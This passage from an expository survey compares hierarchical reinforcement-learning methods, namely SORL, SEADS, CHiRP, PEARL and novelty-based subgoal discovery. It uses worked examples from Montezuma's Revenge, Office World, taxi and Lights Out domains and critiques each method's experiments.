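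"The same effects" must exclude reward, even though the formal definition includes reward in eff⁺. Otherwise the walk from the middle ladder to the right door would need two options, because it is rewarded only when the agent has the key.

The planner also needs to know what each action model is worth. SORL calculates this as

ρ = average reward so far + c(1 − success rate),

where c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploration. If c were 100, a skill that works 20% of the time would get a bonus of 80, and one that works 95% of the time would get a bonus of only 5. The planner therefore favours skills that still need practice. The agent works through the action models in the order in which it found them, and a model gets the bonus only while its turn lasts. A success rate of 95% counts as good enough to move on.

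In each episode, the agent then goes through these steps:

1. It updates the action models and their values.
2. A standard planner called Metric-FF, which can handle numerical quantities, looks for a plan worth more than q, the reward that the last plan actually earned. If there is no such plan, the agent repeats the last one.
3. The agent runs the options in the plan one after another. Each option gets 100 points of internal reward when it reaches its effects, and its network learns from this by deep Q-learning.
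4. Once the plan is finished, the agent switches to the global option and explores at random for the rest of the episode.

The target in step 2 rises as the agent improves. After a plan earns 100 points, the planner has to find one that is predicted to earn more. In the last step, the random moves begin where the plan ended, so an agent that can already fetch the key explores from the left ladder with the key in hand. It would hardly ever have reached this situation by random moves alone.

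SORL lacks SDRL's penalty for subtasks that prove too hard. If a random move once produced a change that the agent cannot learn to repeat, the skill for making that change keeps a success rate near zero and a bonus near the maximum. An agent that followed the rule literally would practise this one skill forever. That did not happen in the first room, where the agent could learn to repeat every change it found.

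### Eleven action models and one plan

In the first room, SORL learned eleven action models, act0 to act10, which share seven options:

| Option | Movement | Model while the key is in the room | Model once the player has the key | Step in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt0 | middle ladder to right ladder | act0 | – | 1 |
| opt1 | middle ladder to right door | act1 | act10 | 6 |
| opt2 | right door to middle ladder | act2 | – | – |
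| opt3 | right ladder to middle ladder | act3 | act8 | 5 |
| opt4 | right ladder to left ladder | act4 | act9 | 2 |
| opt5 | pick up the key | act5 | – | 3 |
| opt6 | left ladder to right ladder | act6 | act7 | 4 |

The six-step plan for 400 points begins with act0, act4 and act5, which fetch the key. After that, the models that require *keyexist* no longer apply, so the planner uses act7, act8 and act10 to return the player to the door.

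The agent had already practised the options it needed for the last three steps. It practised opt1 and opt3 before it first picked up the key, and it trained opt6 without the key (act6) before using it with the key (act7). For example, it learned early on to walk from the middle ladder to the door, although this brought no reward at the time. According to Zhuo and colleagues, this option needed only a little more training once the player was carrying the key.

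The 95% threshold applies to single options, and errors add up over a plan. If each of the six options works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole plan works with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

so about one attempt in four would fail. To bring the whole plan up to 95%, each option would have to work about 99.1% of the time. In practice the options can do better than the threshold, because SORL keeps training them after they have passed it.

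### Results in the first room

SORL reached 400 points in 0.7 million steps, while SDRL and h-DQN each needed more than 1.5 million in the same comparison. The SDRL result fits the figure Lyu and colleagues reported.

SORL was slower at first, taking more than 0.3 million steps to pick up the key. The other two agents had learned to pick it up by then, but they got no further. Zhuo and colleagues explain that random exploration finds the changes near the starting point first, and SORL then trains a skill for each one in turn, whether or not it is on the way to the key. This early practice helps later, when the agent has to go back to the door.

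If this explanation is right, the speed comes largely from sharing options between action models. SDRL, as Zhuo and colleagues set it up, had a separate option for each action model. But options can also be shared between hand-written models. In the original SDRL, people had defined some subtasks as "with or without key", including the climb from the lower right ladder back to the middle platform. They could have done the same for the walk to the door, which they split into two subtasks. Zhuo and colleagues do not report a version of SORL without sharing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sharing options from the effect of learning action models. It does show that the agent can work without hand-written action models and be no slower.

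SORL was tested in a single room, with propositions that people designed for that room. It was also compared with only two other agents, which leaves out some relevant ones. The agent in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, which had a hand-made abstraction of the whole game, got out of the first room and discovered five more when it had a single life per game. (It did poorly in the normal game, where traps require precise timing.) Since then, agents without symbols have gone much further. The Wayfarer agent by Lintunen and Machado trains on the whole game for 200 million frames and uses the same settings for ten games. Its options account for much of its success. After 100 million frames, its median score across the ten games was 2.5 times that of a version without options. SORL's result is therefore evidence that the learning loop works, but we learn little from it about how to play *Montezuma's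 Revenge*.

### Reusing options in Office World

The second test of SORL took place in Office World, a grid with walls, coffee, mail and an office. The agent starts in a random cell and has to deliver coffee in task 1, mail in task 2, and both in task 3. The grid is small enough for the agents to store their values in tables instead of neural networks. SORL earned rewards faster than h-DQN in all three tasks.

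Zhuo and colleagues then started SORL on task 3 with the options it had learned in tasks 1 and 2. It needed about half as many samples as when it started from scratch. The h-DQN agent also improved when it kept what it had learned, so reuse does not require symbols.

This was an easy test of transfer because the map stayed the same and task 3 combines the first two tasks. Zhuo and colleagues conjecture that SORL could also transfer its knowledge to unseen environments, but did not test this.

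The only later study that uses SORL as a baseline also used Office World. In the system by Yao and colleagues, a large language model labels each option based on the symbolic states before and after it. For instance, if the agent has coffee before the option and has delivered it afterwards, the option is labelled *act(coffee, office)*. When a new option has a familiar label, the agent reuses the trained policy from a library. This agent learned faster than SORL when moving from the single deliveries to the combined one, and also in the reverse order.

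Yao and colleagues point out that in *Montezuma's Revenge* the language model gave act3 and act8 the same label, since both take the player from the right ladder to the middle ladder. SORL already uses one option for these two because their effects are equal, so the labels contributed less than this example suggests.

### Preconditions that copy the whole state

SORL's action models are very specific because each one copies the entire symbolic state into its preconditions. In the table of eleven models, for example, option 0 takes the player from the middle ladder to the right ladder, which should work just as well with the key as without. But the agent only recorded this change while the key was still in the room. If the player is at the middle ladder with the key, the planner therefore cannot find a way to the right ladder, even though the agent has a trained skill for it.

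With one key, this adds at most one model for each movement, but a movement unrelated to n other yes-or-no facts may need up to 2ⁿ action models, one for each combination of those facts. With the ten yes-or-no attributes for keys and doors in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, a single climb up a ladder could need as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the agent would have to experience each possible one before it could plan with the corresponding model.

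The models also do not generalise over objects. SORL uses propositions rather than predicates, so an agent that has learned to open the right door must learn to open the left door separately. A method that used predicates would have to work out which facts concern the door being opened.

One remedy is to compare models with the same effects and drop the preconditions on which they differ. This works well for opt6, where act6 and act7 differ only in whether the key is still there, so one model that ignores the key could replace both. Konidaris and colleagues' method leaves out irrelevant symbols in a similar way.

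This remedy fails for opt1, however. Its two models, act1 and act10, have the same effects on the player's location, but only act10 earns 300 points. A merged model that ignored the key would predict an average reward for walking to the door, with or without the key. If the agent also generalised act2, the way back from the door, the planner could send the player back and forth to collect this predicted reward repeatedly. This cannot happen in SORL's actual model, because act2 requires the key to be in the room. The copied preconditions are therefore a useful safeguard, though a clumsy one. A better method would have to check that a fact does not affect the reward before dropping it.

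### Merging preconditions

The second weakness concerns options that serve several action models. When a new action model shares an existing option, the preconditions of the option have to change, because it can now start in more situations. Zhuo and colleagues define the new preconditions as the union of the old and the new ones, separately for pre⁺ and pre⁻. For opt1, this gives:

| | pre⁺ | pre⁻ |
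|---|---|---|
| act1 | atMiddleLadder, keyexist | the other three locations |
| act10 | atMiddleLadder | keyexist, the other three locations |
| union for opt1 | atMiddleLadder, **keyexist** | **keyexist**, the other three locations |

The option can start only if everything in pre⁺ is true and everything in pre⁻ is false. So *keyexist* would have to be true and false at the same time, and opt1 could never start again. This is a mistake because an option that works in more situations needs a condition that is easier to satisfy, and adding conditions to a list makes it harder to satisfy.

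The method needs a disjunction (an "or") so that the option can start if the preconditions of either act1 or act10 hold. These preconditions differ only in the key, so the disjunction simplifies to being at the middle ladder.

Taking the intersection instead, which keeps only the conditions that both models share, gives the right answer for opt1 but can be too permissive. Suppose an option has worked with the key in hand and the lamp on, and also without the key and with the lamp off. These cases share no condition on the key or the lamp, so the intersection would also allow the option to start with the key in hand and the lamp off, which the agent has never tried.

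The error is probably in the written definition, not the program, because SORL reached 400 points with shared options and could not have done so if opt1 had become unusable. The planner is also unaffected, since it uses the action models, which keep their separate preconditions. But anyone implementing SORL from the paper has to replace the union with a disjunction.

The test for ending an option can also cause trouble, because it checks only the facts that the option is supposed to change. For example, an office robot's option for fetching coffee may take it across the mail cell, where it picks up the mail by accident. The option still counts as a success once the robot has the coffee. But the next action model in the plan may have been copied from a state without mail, in which case its preconditions no longer hold.

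Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*. Much as in SDRL, the agent gets a planning model from people and derives its options from it. Each option has a frame, the set of facts that should stay as they are, and the agent loses internal reward if it changes any of them. The robot would then learn to walk around the mail. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed frame also makes learning easier, because the option has to deal with fewer states. In small grid worlds with several rooms, their method learned from less data than the methods they compared it with. SORL could use the same penalty, since the action models it learns already list what each option should change.

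### Hierarchical task networks

A plan for the whole game would have many more than six steps, and searching for it one option at a time could take a long time. A hierarchical task network (HTN) gives the planner compound tasks, such as "fetch the key", and methods that break each task into smaller ones until only ordinary actions remain. In the first room, a method for "fetch the key" would list going to the right ladder, going to the left ladder and picking up the key. The planner could then treat these three steps as one.

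The conference version of SORL mentions learning hierarchical task networks (HTNs) as future work. In the extended version, Zhuo and colleagues add an algorithm for this, SORL-HTN, and claim in the introduction that it "significantly outperforms" SORL. The claim is unsupported because the paper contains no experiment with SORL-HTN. It is also unclear how much a hierarchy could help in a room where the best plan has six steps.

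Mu, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested a related system in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It combines an HTN planner with symbolic options for several cooperating agents. In one of the two tests, one agent has to stand at a lever so that the other can enter the room with the treasure. In the other, two agents have to push a box to a target, but agents without guidance tend to settle for a closer trap that gives a smaller reward. Mu and colleagues report clearly better results than earlier multi-agent methods.

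However, people designed the hierarchy. They drew a tree with the final goal at the root and the necessary intermediate states below it, and the program took the planning methods and the options from the tree's branches. The experiments are evidence that a good hierarchy helps agents explore, but not that an agent can learn one, as SORL-HTN would have to.

### Learning skills from a symbolic map alone

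SORL trains an option to repeat a change only after that change has happened at random. *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler, 2022) presents an agent called SEADS. Like SORL, SEADS is given a hand-made map from low-level states to symbols, but it starts with a fixed number of numbered skills and trains them all at the same time to do different things.

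Their main example is the game Lights Out on a 5 × 5 board. Pressing a field toggles its light and those of its direct neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off. The agent controls a robot arm, so it must learn both which fields to press and how to reach and press them. The symbolic state z consists of 25 yes-or-no facts, one for each light. A skill ends when any light changes or time runs out.

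SEADS trains a neural network, called the forward model, to predict the symbolic state z′ after skill k. At the same time, it trains the skills to maximise the mutual information between the skill and its outcome:

I(z′; k | z) = H(z′ | z) − H(z′ | z, k)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the skills together lead to many different boards. The second is small if the outcome is predictable once the skill is known. So in the best set of skills, each skill reliably does something that no other skill does, which in this game means one skill per field.

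To turn this into a reward for a single attempt, SEADS compares how well skill k explains the outcome with how well all K skills explain it:

R = log [ q(z′ | z, k) / Σⱼ q(z′ | z, j) ] + log K

Here q is the forward model's probability, and the sum runs over all skills. With 25 skills, the reward for an outcome that only one skill can produce is log 25 ≈ 3.2. The reward falls to log 12.5 ≈ 2.5 if two skills are equally likely to produce it, and to 0 if all 25 are.

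The difference between 3.2 and 2.5 is small, and the agent sometimes got stuck with two skills for the same field. Achterhold and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best competing skill, so that duplicates score nothing. They also add a bonus for changes that are unlikely under the forward model. The third improvement applies early in training, when a skill often presses a field that the model associates with another skill. SEADS then stores the attempt under the other skill's number, while making sure that every skill keeps its share of the data. On the hardest version of Lights Out, leaving out any one of the three clearly reduced the number of moves the agent found.

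After training, the agent uses the forward model to search for the shortest sequence of skills that leads to the goal. It plans again after each skill in case something went wrong. Achterhold and colleagues tested it on Lights Out and on Tile Swap, in which the player sorts nine numbered chips by swapping neighbours. They combined each game with a simple cursor, a simulated arm with two joints (Reacher) and a simulated robot arm with fingers (Jaco). All test boards were solvable in at most five moves:

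| Control | Lights Out moves found (of 25) | Tile Swap moves found (of 12) | Lights Out boards solved | Tile Swap boards solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cursor | 24.9 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Reacher | 24.3 | 11.8 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Jaco | 23.6 | 11.5 | 94.9% | 98.8% |

Two other agents, one with a hierarchy and one without, made no progress with the Jaco arm. SEADS also worked on a real robot arm that pressed fields on a tablet. After about 160,000 interactions, or 43.5 hours, it solved all 25 test boards.

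Lights Out would be very hard for SORL. A press in the middle of the board flips five lights, and which of them go on or off depends on their current state. SORL would treat each of these 2⁵ = 32 combinations as a different effect and train a separate option for it. Over the whole board, it would learn 512 options for 25 arm movements. It would also need a new action model for each of the roughly 34 million board configurations in which it pressed a field. SEADS avoids this because its forward model predicts which lights will flip, not whether they end up on or off. A given press flips the same lights in every configuration, so the network can generalise.

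In return, SEADS is less readable than SORL, because it represents what each skill does in a neural network instead of a list of preconditions and effects. It also doesn't learn preconditions, since Achterhold and colleagues assume that every skill can start in every state. This is true of pressing a field but not of opening a locked door.

SEADS needs the number of skills in advance, though a few too many do no harm, since the agent found about as many moves with 30 skills as with 25. Larger boards are harder, and on a 13 × 13 board the agent had found only 119 of the 169 moves after 1.5 million steps. Search time also grows quickly, from about 2 seconds for boards that need five moves to about 300 seconds for boards that need nine. The method tries to find a skill for every possible change in the symbols. That suits a board game, in which every change is a legal move, but in a richer environment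 most of the changes an agent could learn to cause would be useless to it.

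## How an agent decides where a skill should begin and end

SORL and SEADS end a skill when a symbol changes, so the people who write the symbols also decide where skills can end. An agent without predefined symbols has to choose the endpoints itself, from almost every moment of its experience. For example, a taxi driving to a passenger passes through thousands of positions, and a skill could end at any of them. A poor choice hampers planning, because a planner can chain two skills only if the first ends where the second can start.

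One approach is to learn a skill's boundaries from reward. Option-Critic, a 2017 method, adjusts the policies and termination conditions of its options together to increase the return. Abdulhai, Kim and colleagues argue in *Context-Specific Representation Abstraction for Deep Option Learning* that each option still has to deal with the whole state space, so the problem is not broken into simpler ones and the agent has more to search through than it would without options.

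Two later methods use explicit rules instead. CHiRP ends a skill where the distinctions that matter for the task change, while an algorithm by Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris ends one where the agent meets something new.

### Conditional abstraction trees

Nayyar and Srivastava (2025), in *Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain CHiRP with a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. CHiRP needs a factored state, which here has four variables:

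- x and y, the taxi's coordinates, each between 0 and 5;
- l, the passenger's location, which is one of four stops or 0 for anywhere else;
- p, which is 1 if the passenger is in the taxi and 0 otherwise.

CHiRP groups these states with a conditional abstraction tree. *Conditional Abstraction Trees for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava, 2023) introduced this structure. The root contains every state, and each branch narrows the range of at least one variable. The leaves are the abstract states. One leaf might cover all states with x from 2.5 to 5, y from 0 to 2.5, l equal to 3 or 4, and p = 0. The agent learns one value per action for each leaf, so it treats all the states in a leaf alike.

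The tree starts out very coarse. To decide which leaves to split, the agent looks at its temporal-difference errors, which measure how far the result of an action differs from what the agent expected:

error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return after action a in state s, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the errors for one action vary a lot within a leaf, the leaf probably combines states that the agent should treat differently.

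Dadvar and colleagues use a 4 × 4 grid with a pit at (2, 2) and a goal at (4, 4). The agent receives −1 for each move, −10 for falling into the pit and +10 for reaching the goal. Suppose the tree has split the grid into four quadrants and all values are still zero. In the quadrant with the pit, moving right from (1, 2) lands the agent in the pit and gives an error of −10, while moving right from (1, 1) or (2, 1) gives −1. These three errors have a standard deviation of about 4.2. The errors for moving left are all −1, so their standard deviation is 0. The agent therefore has a reason to split this quadrant.

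In their refined grid, columns 3 and 4 are grouped in rows 1 and 2 but separate in rows 3 and 4, while columns 1 and 2 are separate in rows 1 and 2 but grouped in rows 3 and 4. The tree is "conditional" because the values of some variables determine how finely it divides the others. In the taxi problem, the agent needs small leaves near the passenger before the passenger is on board (p = 0), and near the destination afterward.

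Grouping states into the leaves of a tree can break the Markov property, since the next leaf may depend on exactly where the agent is in the current leaf. Splitting the leaves with the most varied errors reduces this problem. In the worst case, the tree for a discrete environment grows until every state has its own leaf. Dadvar and colleagues say that even then, the agent carries over much of what it learned with the coarser leaves, and that in practice it needs little data.

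### Cutting a solution where the tree changes

CHiRP identifies the endpoints of options after the agent has learned a working policy. It runs the policy once, records the sequence of states, and divides that sequence into options.

The agent first picks out context variables, which change rarely and which the tree divides finely. In the taxi problem, p qualifies because it changes only when the passenger gets in or out, and the tree separates its two values completely. The coordinates x and y do not qualify because they change with nearly every move.

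For each recorded state, CHiRP then keeps only the part of the tree that agrees with the current context variables. Before the pick-up this leaves out every node that requires p = 1, and afterwards every node that requires p = 0. The distance between two such reduced trees, starting from the root, follows a simple rule for each node n:

- if both trees contain n, add up the distances for all its children;
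- if only one tree contains n, the distance is the depth of the subtree below n.

Suppose the root splits on p, with three further levels under p = 0 and two under p = 1. While the taxi drives to the passenger, the reduced tree stays the same, so the distance from one step to the next is 0. At the pick-up, the branch for p = 1 replaces the branch for p = 0, so the distance jumps to 3 + 2 = 5.

CHiRP places endpoints on both sides of each jump that exceeds a threshold, and also at the start and the goal. The taxi's recording therefore has five endpoints: the start, just before the pick-up, just after the pick-up, just before the drop-off, and the goal. The stretches between them are the four options that Nayyar and Srivastava report for this domain: drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, and drop off.

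Each option ends in the leaf of the tree where its stretch ends. It can begin in the leaf where the stretch starts, or in neighbouring leaves that the taxi passed through along the way. The start and end conditions are both ranges of variables, such as "p = 1 and x between 0 and 1.25", so a person can read them. Each option also gets its own copy of the tree, which the agent can refine without affecting the other options.

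Nayyar and Srivastava set the threshold to 0 in all their experiments, so the size of a jump doesn't matter. Any change of context counts if the tree has divided at least one of the two branches further. Where a skill begins and ends therefore depends mostly on the choice of context variables.

Some tasks have no context variables, or have long stretches between changes of context. For these, CHiRP has a second measure, which compares the positions of two leaves in the full tree:

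σ = w₁ · (D − d + 1) + w₂ · (k₁ + k₂) / 2

D is the depth of the whole tree, and d is the depth of the smallest node that contains both leaves. The numbers k₁ and k₂ count the branches from that node down to each leaf, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The distance is large if the leaves belong to very different parts of the tree. CHiRP adds an endpoint wherever σ exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest σ in the stretch. In the taxi, office and Minecraft domains this fraction was 1, which switches the rule off because no step can exceed the maximum. In the two navigation-only domains it was 0.95, so CHiRP cut a stretch only where σ was more than 95% of its largest value.

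### Planning over the endpoints

When a new task arrives, the agent looks up the leaves that contain the start and the goal, then searches for a path between them with A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. CHiRP uses σ for the estimate. The path can include both the agent's existing options and rough steps between larger nodes higher in the tree. The costs favour fine steps over rough ones.

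A run of rough steps marks a gap that no existing option covers. CHiRP replaces those steps with a new option that has a beginning and an end but no policy yet, and the agent learns the policy by practising. In the first task there are no options, so the whole task becomes one gap. After solving it, the agent cuts the solution into options as described above.

CHiRP checks whether two options fit together by applying the plan-graph test of Konidaris and colleagues to leaves. The planner uses only the most likely ending of each option, so it can underestimate the risk of a plan. If an option ends somewhere else, the agent plans again from there.

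### Twenty tasks in a row

Nayyar and Srivastava tested CHiRP in five simulated domains with random disturbances: a maze, a building with four rooms, an office with coffee and mail, the taxi, and a simplified Minecraft in which the agent collects materials for an axe. In each domain, the agent faced 20 tasks in sequence, with different starts, goals, dynamics and rewards. Each task had a fixed limit on steps, from 1.5 million in the maze to 4 million in the taxi and office domains. A task counted as solved if the learned policy reached the goal in at least 90 of 100 runs. They repeated the sequence ten times.

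They compared CHiRP with three other agents:

| Agent | Learns options | Learns an abstraction tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiRP | yes | yes | best in all five domains |
| CAT+RL | no | yes | second best |
| Option-Critic | yes | no | failed to solve tasks within the budget |
| PPO | no | no | failed to solve tasks within the budget |

CAT+RL is the earlier method by Dadvar and colleagues. PPO is a widely used deep reinforcement-learning method that improves a network's policy in small steps. Nayyar and Srivastava say Option-Critic did badly partly because it has no initiation sets and does not plan ahead, so it often started options where they were useless.

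The comparison with CAT+RL is the most informative because both agents use the same kind of tree, so the tree alone does not explain CHiRP's success. But CHiRP also cuts solutions into options, keeps those options for later tasks and plans with them. Nayyar and Srivastava did not test a version that cuts solutions at other points, such as at regular intervals. The experiment therefore supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the choice of endpoints contributed.

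### Actions with continuous parameters

CHiRP also assumes that the agent can observe the full state and has a fixed list of discrete actions. In the longer version of their paper, Nayyar and Srivastava suggest parameterised actions for future work. These combine a choice with a number, as in "turn left by this angle" or "brake with this force".

In a December 2025 follow-up, *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava present PEARL, a method that gives each leaf of the state tree a further tree for each action, which divides the range of the action's parameter. In the middle of a room, a robot may need only the rough instruction to move left by 0.25 to 0.5 units, and the agent picks a random number in that range. In a narrow passage, the agent needs a finer range, such as 0 to 0.1.

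PEARL also changes the rule for deciding what to split. Temporal-difference errors are a useful guide early on, when the agent's value estimates are still unreliable. Later, the values themselves become more informative. PEARL therefore ranks each pair of a leaf and an action range by

H = β · SD(errors) + (1 − β) · SD(values),

where SD is the standard deviation. The weight β starts at 1 and falls as training goes on. In the experiments, this mixture worked better than errors or values alone.

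A plain tree splits the ranges of variables into equal parts, so all its boundaries run parallel to the axes. PEARL can also group the states in a leaf by how similar their errors and values are, then fit boundaries of any shape between the groups, such as one that follows a slanted wall.

Nayyar and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of four domains: an office, a pinball game, parcel transport between cities, and a shot at a football goal. With either kind of boundary, PEARL did better than HyAR and MP-DQN, two deep-learning methods made for such actions. HyAR learned a useful policy only in the football task, and MP-DQN failed in all four domains. Nayyar and colleagues had removed the hand-made starting weights that both methods normally use. The free-form boundaries gave the best results overall. In the transport domain, a cautious setting performed as well as equal cuts while using fewer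 abstract states.

However, PEARL does not create options. It shows that trees can handle parameterised actions, but someone would still have to combine it with CHiRP's rules for endpoints. The free-form boundaries could then become a new problem, because a region with a curved edge is much harder to write as a readable precondition than a range of x and y.

### The trouble with recreating a whole state

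CHiRP needs variables such as p, which an agent that sees only a screen doesn't have. The usual way to give such an agent a skill is to pick an interesting image from its past and reward it for reaching that image again. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, call this state-reaching and argue that most methods for discovering options rely on it. Some of these methods compare every pixel with the target and others use a learned measure of similarity, but all of them compare the whole state.

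One example is a robot that takes a cup from a cluttered table. If the goal is to recreate the whole scene, the skill depends on the position of everything else on the table. With five other objects, each in one of four places, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 goals for the same grasp. Each goal is also hard to learn, because the agent rarely reaches it and so rarely gets a reward. In a large environment, the agent may never be able to recreate a past state exactly.

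SORL has a similar problem at the start of an option, where it copies the entire symbolic state into the preconditions. The robot needs an abstract subgoal that fixes the position of the cup without constraining the other objects. Bagaria and colleagues' algorithm is designed to find such subgoals from images.

### From a novelty spike to a subgoal

The algorithm first measures how novel each state is. A state the agent has visited N times has a novelty of roughly 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Exact counts don't work for images because hardly any image occurs twice, so a neural network estimates the novelty and gives similar images similar scores.

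After each stretch of exploration, the agent checks the most novel state it reached. If that state's novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent creates a new option. It then compares the state with less novel ones from the same stretch to find out which features made it novel.

Suppose the agent has just opened a yellow door for the first time, in a state with a novelty of 0.90. The program takes three features from the image: the agent's position, the door and a key. It resets each of them in turn to its appearance in a dull state and measures the novelty again:

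| Feature reset | Novelty afterwards | Drop | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's position | 0.85 | 0.05 | no |
| door | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes |
| key | 0.88 | 0.02 | no |

With a threshold of 0.1, which Bagaria and colleagues use in their two simpler domains, only the door remains. The program stores this part of the image and builds a classifier that checks only that part. The new option ends when the classifier finds an open yellow door, wherever the agent and the key are. The same classifier supplies the reward for training the option's policy.

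Resetting one feature at a time fails if two features each make the state novel on their own. For example, an agent might enter a new room while carrying a sword for the first time. If the novelty is 0.90, resetting only the room might lower it to 0.88, resetting only the sword to 0.87, and resetting both to 0.20. The program would discard both features because neither reset alone lowers the novelty much.

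For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the algorithm therefore uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of adding the features. The room adds 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is 0.345. The sword's value is 0.355, and the two values add up to the full difference of 0.70.

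Exact Shapley values for 20 features would require evaluating over a million combinations, so the program approximates them with DeepSHAP, which works backwards through the novelty network. It keeps the features whose contribution is more than one standard deviation above the average for that image. If the scene with the sword had eight more features that contributed nothing, and all ten features were the same size, the cut-off would be about 0.21 and the program would keep both the room and the sword.

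The classifier settles only where an option ends. Its beginning depends on what the agent has learned so far. The agent estimates its chance of reaching the subgoal from the current state, with distant successes counting for less, and it can start the option if the estimate is above a threshold of 0.1. As the policy improves, the initiation set grows. (In *Montezuma's Revenge* there is no fixed threshold, and the agent simply picks an option less often if the estimate is low.)

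The agent chooses among the available options at random, but favours those that have earned rewards or that lead to places worth exploring. Once it reaches the subgoal, it explores from there, much as SORL does from the end of its last plan.

### Tests against whole-image subgoals

Bagaria and colleagues used three domains in which the agent sees only images. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key and unlock a door. In a visual version of the taxi problem, it has to take a passenger to one of eight destinations on a 10 × 10 grid. In both, the agent gets no reward until it completes the task. The third domain is *Montezuma's Revenge*.

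Each agent had five training runs, each with a different random seed. Two of the comparison agents, R2D2 and CFN, had no options. R2D2 explores by making occasional random moves, and CFN also gets a reward for novelty. The third, Pixel Equality, discovers subgoals the same way as the new agent, but its classifiers compare the entire image instead of the selected features.

The agent with abstract subgoals had the best final score in all three domains. Pixel Equality beat CFN in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two. Options therefore helped consistently only when their subgoals ignored most of the image.

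This comparison is complicated because an agent looks for new subgoals only after reaching an old one, so an agent whose subgoals are hard to reach also discovers fewer of them. Bagaria and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A separate agent first explored the game and collected a fixed set of novel states. Both methods then built their own classifiers for these states, and neither could add more subgoals. Over four seeds, the agent with abstract subgoals averaged about 1,100 points, and Pixel Equality averaged 0.

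The two agents differed only in their classifiers, so this is good evidence that the choice of features matters. But Pixel Equality is an extreme form of state-reaching. It requires the squared differences over all pixels to add up to less than 0.01, which is almost impossible in a game with moving enemies, a score and a count of lives. A looser measure of similarity between whole images might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

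The discovered subgoals vary greatly in how widely they apply. One classifier in *Montezuma's Revenge* checks only whether the player is in a certain part of the screen, so it applies in many rooms. Another requires the player to pick up the key with exactly one life left, although the number of lives is irrelevant to picking it up. The number of options grew quickly at first, then began to level off at around 200, partly because the program ignores a novel state if an existing classifier was triggered within a few steps of it.

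Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some subgoals depend on things the agent cannot control, such as the position of a moving enemy. They suggest filtering out these subgoals by estimating which features the agent can influence. The algorithm also relies on existing image-processing programs to find candidate features, and these programs tend to pick out distinct objects.

Bagaria and colleagues describe their classifiers as predicates in the planning sense, but their agent does not learn action models or plan with the classifiers. It chooses among options at random, and they propose replacing this random choice with the kind of planning that Konidaris and colleagues developed.

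### Where each rule chooses badly

CHiRP treats a point as a good place to end a skill if different distinctions matter before and after it. Bagaria and colleagues' algorithm chooses a point that is new to the agent and keeps only the features that make it new.

The rules also become usable at different times. CHiRP finds endpoints by dividing up a solution, so the agent must first solve a task, or at least one option within it. If a game gives no points for ordinary moves and the agent never reaches a reward, all its temporal-difference errors are 0, and it cannot tell where the tree needs more detail. This would be a serious obstacle in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random moves rarely reach the key. The agent can use novelty from the first step, but novelty is unrelated to the task, so the agent may practise many skills that never earn a point.

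A simple corridor shows how CHiRP can cut in the wrong place. It runs from x = 0 to x = 8, and from x = 7 onwards the floor is icy, so the robot has to move differently. The sensible endpoint is at 7. The only variable is x, which changes all the time, so there is no context variable and the decision falls to σ. Suppose the tree has repeatedly halved the range that contains the edge of the ice, which gives the leaves [0, 4), [4, 6), [6, 7) and [7, 8). With D = 3 and both weights equal to 0.5, the distances are:

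| Crossing at | D − d + 1 | (k₁ + k₂) / 2 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| x = 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| x = 7 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the fraction at 0.95, an endpoint needs a σ above 2.61, so CHiRP cuts the corridor at x = 4. It cuts there because the tree happened to make its first split at that point, even though nothing changes there. The edge of the ice gets the lowest score of the three.

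The novelty rule fails on places that are important but familiar. For example, suppose an office robot starts every episode at its charging station and has to return there before its battery runs out. After 10,000 visits, the station has a novelty of about 0.01. The robot would create options for unusual corners of the building but might never create one for going back to charge. CHiRP could find this endpoint if the state included a variable for whether the robot is charging and the robot had already solved a task that involved charging.

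Neither rule tests whether the agent can cause the change that the rule selects. This is why Bagaria and colleagues' agent ends up with subgoals about moving enemies. CHiRP could have the same problem if the taxi's state included the weather. Rain starts and stops rarely, and it affects how the taxi should drive, so the weather would probably become a context variable. If it began to rain during the recorded trip, CHiRP would place an endpoint there and create an option that ends when it rains. The taxi could then drive around for a long time, waiting for the reward.

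## Where the symbols come from and what is still supplied by hand

CHiRP can split a taxi ride at the pick-up only because a person gave it a variable that records whether the passenger is on board. Most agents in this field depend on such help, although researchers often present them as learning from raw data. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) describes learning symbols and skills from "raw task demonstrations", but the data already list the type and position of every object. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary camera images, but people supply the robot's skills.

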